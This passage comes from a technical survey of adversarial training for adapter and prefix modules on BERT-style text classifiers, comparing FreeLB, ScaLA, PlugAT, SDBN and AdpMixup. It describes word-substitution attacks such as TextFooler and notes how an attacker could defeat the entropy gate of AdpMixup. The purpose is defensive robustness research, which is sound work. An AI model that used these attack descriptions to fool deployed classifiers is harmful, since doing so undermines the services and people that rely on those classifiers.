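Each PGD ascent step takes two units of compute whether or not the model is frozen. Adapters still save one unit per update, but that is only a ninth of the total with three ascent steps, compared with a third in clean training. FreeLB suits adapters better because its weight gradients require little extra compute when only the adapter is trained. Zhu and colleagues say these gradients add almost no compute, which is close to true for an adapter but overstated for full fine-tuning.

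More of the memory saving from adapters remains. Adam, the usual optimizer, stores two numbers for each trained parameter in addition to its gradient. At four bytes per number, all three take about 1.3 gigabytes when training all of BERT-base and 29 megabytes when training only bottleneck adapters of width 64. Training must still store the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for long texts these can take more memory than the optimizer does.

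In *ScaLA*, Zhang, Naresh and He (2022) measured how long adversarial fine-tuning takes on BERT and RoBERTa. ScaLA fine-tunes the whole network with large batches and adds adversarial noise to the word vectors with a single ascent step. The noise is meant to recover the accuracy that large batches lose. On BERT-base, with a batch of about a thousand sentences and 32 GPUs, training with noise throughout took 2.0 to 2.2 times as long as training without it, depending on the dataset. Average clean accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.5%.

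Most of that gain came from the later part of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained normally at first and added the noise only later, average accuracy was 89.4% and training took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it did without noise. On QNLI, a question-answering task in GLUE, one ascent step gave the best accuracy, and training time rose almost in proportion to the number of steps.

ScaLA's advertised speedup of 2.7 to 9.8 times comes from comparing large batches with small ones. Large-batch training without the adversarial noise was faster still, so the speedup does not show that adversarial training is faster than clean training. A more informative comparison is with FreeLB, which took 2.9 times as long as ScaLA on MNLI and 2.6 times as long on SST-2, for about the same accuracy. The same comparison lists plain BERT as slower than both, but BERT was trained with small batches, and on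 SST-2 with one GPU instead of 32.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary text and ran no attacks, so a single late ascent step may not be enough for robustness. One-step attacks have shown encouraging results on images. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning of an image transformer took a quarter as long with one-step attacks as with multi-step PGD. Average robustness was 0.39 points lower for small perturbations and 1.39 points lower for perturbations twice as large.

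Rewriting attacks take far more compute when they run inside the training loop. TextFooler averages 166 queries for a one-sentence film review, and each query is a forward pass, while a clean adapter update takes the equivalent of two forward passes. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) timed three other substitution attacks inside the loop. Training with these attacks took 12 to 13 times as long as clean training on short film reviews and 19 to 20 times as long on IMDB. Training with embedding perturbations, using up to three ascent steps, took about twice as long as clean training.

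### Why the two kinds of example differ

Zhu and colleagues' embedding attack can alter word vectors in ways that no change of wording could, but it can only move them within the ball. It is therefore not "strictly stronger" than an attack on text, as they claim it is.

In the worked example, the perturbed vector $(0.58, 0.26)$ probably belongs to no word in the vocabulary. If the word has a synonym at $(0.80, 0.60)$, the synonym lies 0.5 from the word's original vector, five times the radius of the ball. If it also lies in the direction of the gradient, the same linear estimate predicts that swapping it in raises the loss by 2.5, compared with 0.50 for the worst perturbation in the ball. A model trained to resist every perturbation in that ball could still fail on the synonym.

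The mismatch looks larger with realistic numbers. TextFooler's similarity rule allows two vectors of length 1 to be up to 0.77 apart. In one check, Zhu and colleagues set the radius to 1% of the length of the whole matrix. For 20 words with vectors of length 1, the attack can then move one word's vector by at most about 0.045, and only if it leaves the others unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of word vectors.

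Zhu and colleagues keep perturbations small because they assume that small ones preserve meaning. Enlarging the ball to include every synonym may also bring in words that change the correct label, and the model would then learn to ignore differences that matter.

A misspelling can make the model split a word into more pieces, which gives the altered sentence more vectors than the original. Adding a matrix $\delta$ cannot reproduce such a misspelling, however large the radius, because $\delta$ has the same shape as the original sentence's matrix.

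### Which source protects against word substitutions

Altinisik and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with each kind of example, then ran four substitution attacks on every model: TextFooler, BAE, A2T and PSO, which searches over combinations of substitutes. They prepared two sets of examples before training, one by back-translation (translating each review into another language and back) and one with SSMBA, which masks words and fills the gaps with a language model's predictions. Three other methods generated new word substitutions during training, and two perturbed the embeddings. One of these two trains on PGD perturbations, and the other, smoothing, penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed vectors.

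The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks, where lower is better. MR is the set of one-sentence reviews.

| Training examples | Attack success, MR (%) | Attack success, IMDB (%) | Clean accuracy, IMDB (%) | Training time, IMDB (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 62.0 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 79.0 |
| Back-translation, prepared | 56.5 | 41.6 | 93.4 | 210.5 |
| SSMBA, prepared | 60.3 | 61.0 | 93.5 | 112.8 |
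| A2T, remade | 56.1 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 1,600.5 |
| A2T with masked-word predictions, remade | 57.2 | 49.2 | 92.7 | 1,494.3 |
| BERT-Attack, remade | 56.1 | 52.6 | 92.6 | 1,495.2 |
| Embedding perturbations, PGD | 60.5 | 66.2 | 93.8 | 158.2 |
| Embedding perturbations, smoothing | 61.5 | 71.4 | 93.2 | 163.4 |

On average, embedding perturbations did little for robustness on MR and reduced it on IMDB. They made models more vulnerable to TextFooler on both datasets. PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate from 82.1% to 87.8% on MR and from 80.6% to 94.7% on IMDB. But it also gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets, which fits FreeLB's gains on GLUE.

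PGD training helped against some attacks. It cut A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9% on MR, the lowest of any method, and from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB. It also cut BAE's success rate on IMDB from 68.8% to 61.0%. A2T uses gradients to select which word to replace, and embedding training tends to flatten those gradients, so A2T may have replaced less effective words. That would not explain the result for BAE, which needs no gradients.

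Altinisik and colleagues conclude that remade word substitutions give the best robustness. Their averages support this only weakly on MR, where the best of these methods beat back-translation by 0.4 points, and contradict it on IMDB, where back-translation did much better in about a seventh of the training time. They suggest that long reviews make it easier to generate good, varied translations. Another possible reason is that back-translation doesn't target any model, so its examples don't lose effectiveness as the model changes, unlike attack examples. The remade substitutions also lowered clean accuracy, perhaps because some of them changed a review's meaning while its label stayed the same.

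The experiment may understate how well embedding perturbations work, because Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a limit of 0.1 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*. With this larger limit, FreeLB raised BERT-base's average accuracy on AdvGLUE, the fixed set of altered GLUE inputs, from 35.4% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the film-review part from 32.3% to 31.6%.

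Wu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the uneven results. On some tasks, they found, the perturbations mostly fooled the final classifier and barely changed the features that the rest of the network computes. Their method, CreAT, makes the attack change those features as well, by subtracting a similarity term from the loss that the attack maximises:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left[L(X+\delta, y) - \tau\, S\big(h(X),\, h(X+\delta)\big)\right]$$

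Here, $h$ stands for the network's final features, $S$ is their cosine similarity before and after the perturbation, and $\tau$ sets how much the attack concentrates on these features. When Wu and colleagues further pretrained BERT with CreAT and then fine-tuned it normally, it averaged 39.1% on AdvGLUE, compared with 36.4% after the same extra pretraining without an attack. Targeting the final features may suit adapters, which act on those features directly, but Wu and colleagues trained whole networks.

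In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five models that classify the sentiment of Bangla text. Training on text examples from all their attacks together lowered the success rate of every attack. The training set included every attack used in the test, so this does not show that the models would resist an unfamiliar one.

All these comparisons used full fine-tuning. For adapters, the closest result is Cohen and colleagues' large gain from embedding perturbations on Banking77, but they tested random word noise, not an attack. Embedding perturbations are therefore a reasonable way to improve an adapter's clean accuracy, but a doubtful way to make it resist word substitutions. Back-translated text is a sensible first choice for that. If a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeds too often, the next step is to add substitutions made against the current adapter.

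## Training one robust module on a frozen classifier

Embedding perturbations gave little protection against word substitutions in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, but they worked better in *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which used them to train a module for a frozen BERT classifier. An operator can attach such a module to a classifier already in use. Under the TextFooler attack, the module raised the classifier's accuracy from 4.9% to 20.8% on SST-2 and from 12.2% to 36.1% on IMDB.

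### The PlugAT module

The module is a prefix, not a bottleneck adapter, and it has two parts. The input plugin is five trainable vectors placed before the word vectors at the network's input, and BERT processes them like five extra words. The attention plugin is a separate set of 35 trainable vectors for each layer, which the layer processes together with the text. The network then replaces the outputs at those positions with the next layer's 35 vectors.

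Zheng and colleagues found the attention plugin sensitive to its learning rate and starting values. Like Li and Liang, they therefore train a smaller set of vectors $A'$ and a two-layer network that turns them into the plugin $A$:

$$A = W_2\tanh(W_1A' + b_1) + b_2$$

The paper's matrix shapes for this formula would give 35 numbers per layer, not 35 vectors. But its count of 9.9 million trained parameters fits a common design, in which the network takes 35 vectors of width 768, has a hidden layer of width 512, and outputs a key vector and a value vector for each of BERT's 12 layers. That design has 9,876,224 parameters, and the input plugin adds 3,840.

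Nearly all of these parameters belong to the two-layer network. If the operator discards that network after training, as Li and Liang do, about 649,000 numbers remain, or 0.6% of BERT's parameter count. The 9.1% that Zheng and colleagues report is therefore the share trained, and the share stored could be much smaller.

### The training loop and its filter

For each batch, the program adds a little random noise to the word vectors and then takes up to two ascent steps of length 0.03. It limits the total perturbation to 0.1, but two steps can add at most 0.06, so the limit rarely matters. The program then updates the module using only the loss on the perturbed text, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ in the mixed objective. Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure as "free" in the manner of FreeLB, yet their pseudocode trains only on the last perturbation, as PGD does.

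To protect clean accuracy, the program filters the perturbations. After each ascent step it estimates whether training on the perturbed input $X'$ would raise the loss on the clean input $X$. The estimate comes from influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how extra weight on one training example changes the loss on another:

$$F(X', X) = -\nabla L(X)^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(X') \;\approx\; -\nabla L(X)^{T}\, \nabla L(X')$$

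Zheng and colleagues leave out $H$, the curvature of the training loss, to save computation. If $F$ is positive, the two gradients oppose each other, so the program returns to the previous perturbation and takes no more steps.

Suppose the clean gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the adversarial gradient is $(-0.5, 1)$. Their inner product is $-0.5$, so $F = 0.5$ and the program rejects the perturbation. Training on it with a learning rate of 0.1 would change the weights by $(0.05, -0.1)$, lowering the adversarial loss by about 0.125 and raising the clean loss by 0.05. If the previous perturbation had the gradient $(0.5, 1)$, then $F = -0.5$, and training on it would lower the clean loss by 0.05. The rule depends only on the sign of $F$, so the program rejects a perturbation even when training on it is expected to lower the adversarial loss by more than it raises the clean loss.

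To save more computation, Zheng and colleagues calculate $F$ from the last linear layer alone. That layer belongs to the frozen classifier, so the filter compares gradients for weights that training never changes. For a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the inner product also has a simple form, ignoring the bias:

$$\nabla L(X)^{T}\, \nabla L(X') = \big[(p - e_y)\cdot(p' - e_y)\big]\,\big(h\cdot h'\big)$$

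Here $p$ and $p'$ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs, $h$ and $h'$ are the features that reach the last layer, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Both inputs have the same label, so the first factor equals $(1-p_y)(1-p'_y)$ plus the products $p_k p'_k$ for the wrong classes, which can't be negative. The product's sign therefore depends only on $h\cdot h'$, and the filter rejects a perturbation only when it turns the final features by more than a right angle. In effect, the filter limits how far the features may move, whereas Wu and colleagues' CreAT searches for perturbations that move them.

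### What PlugAT achieved

Zheng and colleagues compared PlugAT with four methods that train all of BERT: PGD; FreeLB; TAVAT, which limits the perturbation of each word separately; and InfoBERT, which adds two information-theoretic terms to the loss. They attacked the models with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and training speed relative to PGD.

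| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) | TextBugger (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 26.3 | – |
| SST-2 | PGD | 92.9 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 43.4 | 1× |
| SST-2 | FreeLB | 93.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 42.4 | 2.1× |
| SST-2 | TAVAT | 93.1 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 2.8× |
| SST-2 | InfoBERT | 92.1 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 40.3 | 1.3× |
| SST-2 | PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 4.1× |
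| IMDB | Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 25.8 | – |
| IMDB | PGD | 94.6 | 34.5 | 28.6 | 43.5 | 1× |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 94.7 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 36.0 | 3.4× |
| IMDB | TAVAT | 94.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 32.9 | 4.1× |
| IMDB | InfoBERT | 95.2 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 1.2× |
| IMDB | PlugAT | 93.9 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 44.7 | 6.1× |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from adversarial training, whichever parameters it trains. On SST-2, PGD on the whole network raised accuracy under TextFooler by 11.6 points, and PlugAT raised it by 15.9. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, which limited the perturbation to only 0.003, PGD made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler. The larger perturbations here may explain the difference, although the two studies also differ in other settings.

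PlugAT's lead over the other methods is smaller and less certain. PGD and FreeLB both beat it under TextBugger on SST-2. On IMDB the attacks ran on 1,000 reviews, so an accuracy near 36% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and PlugAT's 1.6-point lead over PGD under TextFooler could easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much results vary between random seeds. PlugAT also had the lowest clean accuracy on IMDB in the table.

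Even with the module, TextFooler turned more than three-quarters of the classifier's correct SST-2 predictions into wrong ones. It needed an average of 126.5 queries per sentence, compared with 98.5 without the module.

PlugAT trained about twice as fast as FreeLB on SST-2 and 1.8 times as fast on IMDB. Freezing the network should save about a third of FreeLB's computation for the same number of ascent steps, which would make training 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the speedup may come from fewer steps or from the filter stopping early, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many steps the other methods took. The module also requires extra computation after training, because it adds 40 positions to sentences that average 19 words on SST-2.

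The ablations, in which Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time, show which parts matter on SST-2:

| Version | Clean (%) | Under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 |
| Without the filter | 91.5 | 21.5 |
| Without the input plugin | 92.1 | 16.7 |
| Without the attention plugin | 91.9 | 6.3 |

The attention plugin provides most of the robustness. With only the five input vectors, the classifier did little better than with no defence. Adding those vectors to the attention plugin still helped by 4.1 points and made training steadier. The filter raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 points.

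Accuracy under attack also depended on the size of the attention plugin, rising until the plugin reached about 35 vectors per layer and then falling slightly. Zheng and colleagues compared sizes on the same two datasets they used for their main results, so choosing the best one may have made those results a little better than they would be on new data.

The comparison doesn't include a bottleneck adapter trained in the same way. Such a control would freeze the same BERT classifier, insert bottleneck adapters of width 256 (about 9.5 million parameters, close to PlugAT's 9.9 million), and use the same perturbations and filter. Without it, the results support adversarial training of a small module but don't show that prefixes are the best choice. Zheng and colleagues report that a module trained on one film-review dataset gives some protection on the other.

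### Adversarially trained prefixes and prefixes tuned at test time

Yang and Liu had less success with the adversarially trained prefixes they used as baselines. In the accompanying blog post, *robust prefix tuning* (2022), they accept that adversarial training, unlike other existing defences, does not require updating and storing an additional model, but they object that it takes far too long and does not suit prefixes.

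PlugAT may have done better because its prefix only had to correct a classifier already trained on the task, while Yang and Liu's prefix had to adapt a pretrained model to the task and make it robust at the same time. Zheng and colleagues also trained PlugAT's prefix through a network with millions of parameters.

Yang and Liu's own method tunes a second prefix at test time. They first record the activations that correctly classified training texts produce in each layer. When a batch of new texts arrives, the method adds the second prefix to the original one and tunes it with the recorded activations as the target, so it needs no labels for the new texts. Yang and Liu report substantial gains over several baselines against five kinds of attack, with similar accuracy on clean text.

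The method shifts computation from training to use, since every batch needs its own tuning. A text's label could also depend on the other texts in its batch, which would be awkward for a service that has to give repeatable answers.

Defences that tune themselves at test time are also easy to overrate. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested a related defence for images, which adds adjustable values to each layer's output and tunes them to bring the activations closer to a simplified version of themselves. On adversarial images made against the underlying classifier, accuracy was 34.5% with the defence and 0% without it. The attack succeeded far more often when it took the tuning into account. Yang and Liu's gains would therefore be convincing only if they held up under an attack on the whole system, including the extra prefix.

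### Small datasets and noisy text

Cohen and colleagues did train bottleneck adapters adversarially, along with LoRA, BitFit and QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model at lower precision. Their main concern was accidental noise in small datasets, and their method, SDBN (short for "small data, big noise"), is simpler than PlugAT. It starts with three epochs of clean training. For the next 10 to 20 epochs, every update uses the loss on perturbed word vectors alone:

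$$\min_{\phi}\; L\big(\theta_0, \phi,\; E(X) + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; y\big), \qquad g = \nabla_{E(X)} L$$

$E(X)$ is the matrix of word vectors, and one forward and one backward pass on the clean input give the gradient $g$. Taking the sign of $g$ moves every number in the matrix up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon = 0.0001$. For a gradient of $(3, -0.01)$, the perturbation is $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, although the second entry hardly affects the loss. Over 20 word vectors of width 768, the perturbation has a length of about 0.012, roughly a fifth of the distance PlugAT's two steps can cover.

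Cohen and colleagues compare this with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the word vectors. They argue that in a space with so many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest. For those 20 words, typically less than a hundredth of the noise's length lies in that direction, so it rarely exposes a particular weakness.

They tested the method with BERT-base on between 5% and 100% of the training data from four datasets: Banking77, IMDB, TREC (classifying questions) and 20 Newsgroups (sorting posts by discussion group). The table shows how many points of clean accuracy SDBN added to each module, with the ordinary bottleneck adapter's accuracy for reference.

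| Dataset | Data used | Adapter, ordinary training (%) | Gain, adapter | Gain, LoRA | Gain, BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 100% | 92.82 | +0.47 | +0.21 | −0.01 |
| Banking77 | 5% | 58.69 | +5.01 | +7.01 | +3.91 |
| TREC | 100% | 91.16 | +0.72 | +0.68 | −0.24 |
| TREC | 5% | 59.32 | +4.60 | +5.72 | +4.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 100% | 68.67 | +0.95 | +0.76 | +0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5% | 59.74 | +1.33 | +2.41 | +1.59 |
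| IMDB | 100% | 87.71 | +1.25 | +0.59 | +0.84 |
| IMDB | 5% | 84.08 | +0.81 | +0.59 | +1.13 |

Across all five data sizes, SDBN raised clean accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in three. It helped most where ordinary training produced low accuracy. With all the data, no module gained more than 1.25 points. On IMDB, where 5% of the data was enough for 84% accuracy, the gains stayed near one point.

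The gains also depend heavily on the model. LoRA gained 23.6 points on a small part of Banking77 with DeBERTa-v3, but 6.4 points with BERT and a tenth of the data, about a thousand questions. The 6.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the accuracy behind it, 72.86%, is also the best result in Cohen and colleagues' search for the right $\epsilon$. They seem to have chosen $\epsilon$ on the same test they report.

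In that search, the useful range of $\epsilon$ was narrow. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 72.9% to 63.0%, below LoRA's 66.4% with ordinary training, and raising it to 0.01 cut accuracy to 4.4%. Limiting the length of the perturbation instead, as PGD and FreeLB do, gave a smaller gain but was less sensitive to the setting. Accuracy was about 70.2% with a limit of either 0.1 or 1.

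Cohen and colleagues also tried perturbing the activations inside BERT's layers, and accuracy fell to between 6% and 7%. They conclude that perturbations should be applied to the word vectors. The test is weak evidence for this, because perturbing the word vectors gave only 57.6% in this test, compared with 72.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up. A perturbation size that suits word vectors may also be far too large or small for a later layer.

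The noise tests used DeBERTa-v3 and about a thousand Banking77 questions. The noise consisted of replaced, deleted or swapped words and various character edits, with one to five changes per question. With a single change, SDBN beat ordinary training and NEFTune by 3 to 8 points, and its advantage remained as the number of changes grew. The averages exclude each method's best and worst runs among ten seeds.

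A variant called SDBN-h adds real misspellings to training, because small perturbations cannot reproduce a misspelling that splits a word into more pieces, as when "card" becomes "crd". It picks a type of edit at random, tries it at each position in the text, and chooses the result $z$ with the largest estimated effect on the loss, $g\cdot(E(z) - E(X))$. For "card" and the deletion edit, the candidates are "ard", "crd", "cad" and "car".

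The estimate assumes that the loss is roughly linear between the original and the misspelling. Cohen and colleagues introduced SDBN-h because the vectors of such misspellings are far from the original vectors, so the estimate may often pick the wrong candidate. Computing the true loss for each candidate would be safer but slower.

Even so, real misspellings helped where small perturbations didn't. On BLESS, a dataset where the task is to name the relation between two words, Cohen and colleagues trained LoRA on a thousand examples:

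| Training | Clean (%) | Deleted character (%) | Swapped characters (%) | Doubled character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| SDBN | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| SDBN-h | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

All three test edits are among the seven types that SDBN-h uses in training. The table therefore shows resistance to those kinds of typo, and other kinds might do more damage.

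Small perturbations were less effective for models that generate answers, so a third variant, SDBN-p, uses GPT-5.2 to write altered versions of each training example and trains on the one with the highest loss. With LoRA and 200 training examples, this raised Llama-2-7B's F1 score on TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, from 68.1 to 80.8 on clean text and from 51.6 to 65.6 on text with deleted characters. On SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B gained only 0.9 points on clean text and 4.9 points when similar-sounding words replaced the originals. Some of the benefit may come from the extra text from a much stronger model, since the ordinary LoRA runs had only the 200 original examples.

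SDBN took 1.37 times as long per batch as ordinary training with bottleneck adapters and 1.40 times as long with LoRA, and it used almost no extra memory. The slowdown is smaller than the twofold one expected from the number of passes through the network, perhaps because small batches of short questions leave much of the processor idle.

Cohen and colleagues report no results under TextFooler or any other attack that searches for a damaging change. Accuracy would be lower under such an attack than under random edits, because an attacker who may make the same edits can try many and keep the one that works. SDBN is still good evidence that adversarial training helps small modules learn from little data.

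### A procedure for training one module

The steps below combine the parts of these methods that have some evidence behind them. No published experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Train a clean baseline.** Train the chosen module on clean text with at least five random seeds. Record each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under a fresh attack.
2. **Start from a working classifier.** Continue from one of these clean modules, or attach a new module to a fine-tuned classifier as PlugAT does.
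3. **Find the perturbation size.** Limit the length of the perturbation and try values a factor of ten apart on validation data. The loss on perturbed text should be higher than the loss on clean text. If it is lower, the step has probably overshot, and Cohen and colleagues divide $\epsilon$ by ten.
4. **Train with two or three ascent steps.** Average the module's gradients over the steps, as in FreeLB, and keep the same dropout pattern throughout.
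5. **Protect clean accuracy.** Give the clean loss a weight of about 0.5, or use PlugAT's filter. The clean term is simpler to add and easier to adjust.
6. **Add altered text for changes that perturbations miss.** Include misspellings if users or attackers are likely to produce them. Back-translation may help against synonyms, but check that it does. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results.
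7. **Try a larger module.** If accuracy under attack is still poor, increase the adapter's width or the prefix's length and repeat from step 1, so that the clean baseline has the same size.
8. **Attack the finished model.** Run the attack from step 1 again, along with at least one that makes a different kind of change, and compare the results with the clean baseline.

### Signs of failure

A fall in clean accuracy, measured against the clean baseline from step 1, is usually a sign of perturbations that are too large or altered text with the wrong label. If accuracy drops by many points at once, the perturbation size is the first thing to reduce, since a tenfold error in it was enough to wipe out SDBN's gain. A loss of about one point is closer to the effect of removing PlugAT's filter, and a larger clean term may correct it.

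When training is unstable, different seeds give widely different results. In Cohen and colleagues' search, the standard deviation rose from 1.2 points at the best $\epsilon$ to 5.7 points at ten times that value, so a growing spread can be an early sign that the perturbations are too large. With prefixes, the module itself may cause the instability. In that case, generating the vectors through a small network, or adding a few input vectors as PlugAT does, may help more than changing the attack.

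The hardest failure to notice is robustness only to the training attack, because the training loss still looks normal. The model resists new embedding perturbations, or the misspellings it was trained on, but its accuracy under TextFooler barely changes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training on PGD perturbations, or on attacks that use gradients to choose replacement characters or words, did not reliably protect models against content injection, where the attacker inserts extra material into a text. If an adapter fails in this way, more epochs with the same perturbations are unlikely to help. It needs to be trained on examples of the change that still causes errors, then tested on an attack that was not used in training.

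## Training separate clean and adversarial adapters and mixing their weights

Nguyen and Le designed AdpMixup to protect text classifiers' accuracy on clean text and to avoid full retraining for each new attack. The method trains one adapter on clean text and a separate adapter for each known attack, using adversarial examples from that attack. For each new text, it averages the adapters' weights in proportions that depend on how certain each adapter's prediction is.

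### Setting the mixing coefficient

With one known attack there are two adapters, with weights $\phi_{clean}$ and $\phi_{adv}$, for the same frozen model $\theta_0$. The mixed model is

$$\theta_0 + \beta\,\phi_{clean} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{adv}$$

The mixing coefficient $\beta$ is 1 for the clean adapter alone and 0 for the adversarial adapter alone. For bottleneck adapters, which Nguyen and Le used, the plus signs are shorthand for averaging the two adapters matrix by matrix and inserting the result into the frozen network.

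The method computes $\beta$ from the entropy of each adapter's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when the adapter gives one label a probability of 1. With two labels it is highest, at about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when both are equally likely. Nguyen and Le expect the clean adapter to be confident on clean text and unsure on adversarial text. They run it on 100 clean training examples, record the lowest and highest entropy, and rescale the entropy of each new input $x$ between these bounds:

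$$a_{clean} = \frac{H_{max} - H(p_{clean}(x))}{H_{max} - H_{min}}$$

A confident clean adapter gives a value near 1. The method computes a second value, $a_{adv}$, from the adversarial adapter's entropy, and $\beta$ is the average of the two. Nguyen and Le call the second calculation "minimum normalization" but do not print its formula. Since $a_{adv}$ is also a weight for the clean adapter, it should be high when the adversarial adapter is unsure, so the natural reading is

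$$a_{adv} = \frac{H(p_{adv}(x)) - H_{min}}{H_{max} - H_{min}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{a_{clean} + a_{adv}}{2}$$

Anyone reproducing the method should check this against the released code.

Suppose the bounds are 0.01 and 0.65 nats for both adapters. For one text, the clean adapter predicts $(0.8, 0.2)$ and the adversarial adapter predicts $(0.95, 0.05)$.

- The clean adapter's entropy is 0.500, so $a_{clean} = (0.65 - 0.500)/0.64 \approx 0.23$.
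- The adversarial adapter's entropy is 0.199, so $a_{adv} = (0.199 - 0.01)/0.64 \approx 0.29$.
- The mixing coefficient is $\beta \approx 0.26$, so the mixed adapter is about a quarter clean and three-quarters adversarial.

If the second formula had the same form as the first, $a_{adv}$ would be 0.71 and $\beta$ would be 0.47. The clean adapter would then get more weight because the adversarial adapter is confident. For an ordinary text where the clean adapter predicts $(0.99, 0.01)$ and the adversarial adapter predicts $(0.7, 0.3)$, $\beta$ is about 0.93.

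A classifier is usually confident on its own training data, so the upper bound, which is the highest of 100 entropies, may be low. If it were 0.30, the clean adapter's entropy of 0.500 would give $a_{clean} = -0.69$. Nguyen and Le do not mention limiting the values to between 0 and 1, but an implementation should probably do so.

A more serious weakness is that entropy measures uncertainty, and a classifier can be confident in a wrong label. TextFooler stops once the label flips, which often leaves the classifier nearly undecided, so high entropy is a good sign of that attack. But an attacker could keep substituting words until the clean adapter was confidently wrong. If the clean adapter gave the correct label a probability of only 0.05 in the example above, its entropy would be 0.199 and $\beta$ would rise to 0.50.

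With $m$ known attacks, the method pairs the clean adapter with each adversarial adapter in turn, computes a coefficient $\beta_l$ for each pair, and averages the resulting models:

$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\Big[\beta_l\,\phi_{clean} + (1-\beta_l)\,\phi_{adv}^{(l)}\Big]$$

For two attacks with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.40, the clean adapter gets a weight of 0.33, and the adversarial adapters get 0.37 and 0.30. To defend against another attack, the operator trains one more adapter and leaves the others unchanged.

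The method is named after mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. Nguyen and Le argue that blending weights can stand in for blending texts, since there is no obvious way to blend words. They show that the two approaches agree when the data are all clean or all adversarial. This does not prove that they agree in between, so the case for mixing weights depends on experiments.

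### Why adapters average better than whole models

A model soup is one model made by averaging the weights of several trained models. It costs no more to run than a single model, whereas an ensemble runs every model and averages their outputs. The two give similar results when the trained weights are close together. For two sets of weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ that differ by $d$, a second-order approximation of the network's output $f$ gives

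$$f(\beta\phi_1 + (1-\beta)\phi_2) \approx \beta f(\phi_1) + (1-\beta) f(\phi_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(1-\beta)\, d^{T} C\, d$$

where $C$ is the curvature of $f$. The first two terms are the ensemble's output, and the last is the error from averaging weights. It grows with the square of the distance between the two models.

Nguyen and Le's reason for mixing adapters is that two models with adapters share all their frozen weights, so only the adapters contribute to the distance $d$, rather than potentially every weight as in full fine-tuning. But a small number of trainable parameters does not guarantee a small $d$. They trained BERT's adapters at a learning rate 8 to 20 times higher than they used for the whole network, so each adapter weight may have changed a lot.

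*Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), an earlier version of this work, is useful evidence because it mixed the two adapters with a fixed $\beta$ and did not use entropy. The table shows its RoBERTa results, averaged over five datasets. "Joint training" means training one model on clean and adversarial text together.

| Method | TextFooler, clean (%) | TextFooler, adversarial (%) | PWWS, clean (%) | PWWS, adversarial (%) |
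|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two whole models | 90.3 | 53.8 | 89.1 | 57.5 |
| Average of two adapters | 90.7 | 60.7 | 90.1 | 68.1 |
| Joint training | 90.1 | 64.1 | 89.6 | 69.6 |

Averaging adapters gave 7 to 11 points higher adversarial accuracy than averaging whole models, at about the same clean accuracy. It still trailed joint training by 3.5 points under TextFooler and 1.6 under PWWS, though its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Averaging adapters in fixed proportions was therefore no clear improvement on ordinary adversarial training.

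Accuracy is also sensitive to $\beta$ when whole models are mixed. For SST-2 and PWWS, the averaged model's clean accuracy was 90.3% at $\beta = 0.8$ but 65.4% at $\beta = 0.5$. In the same study, Nguyen and Le found that accuracy changed much less with $\beta$ when they mixed adapters.

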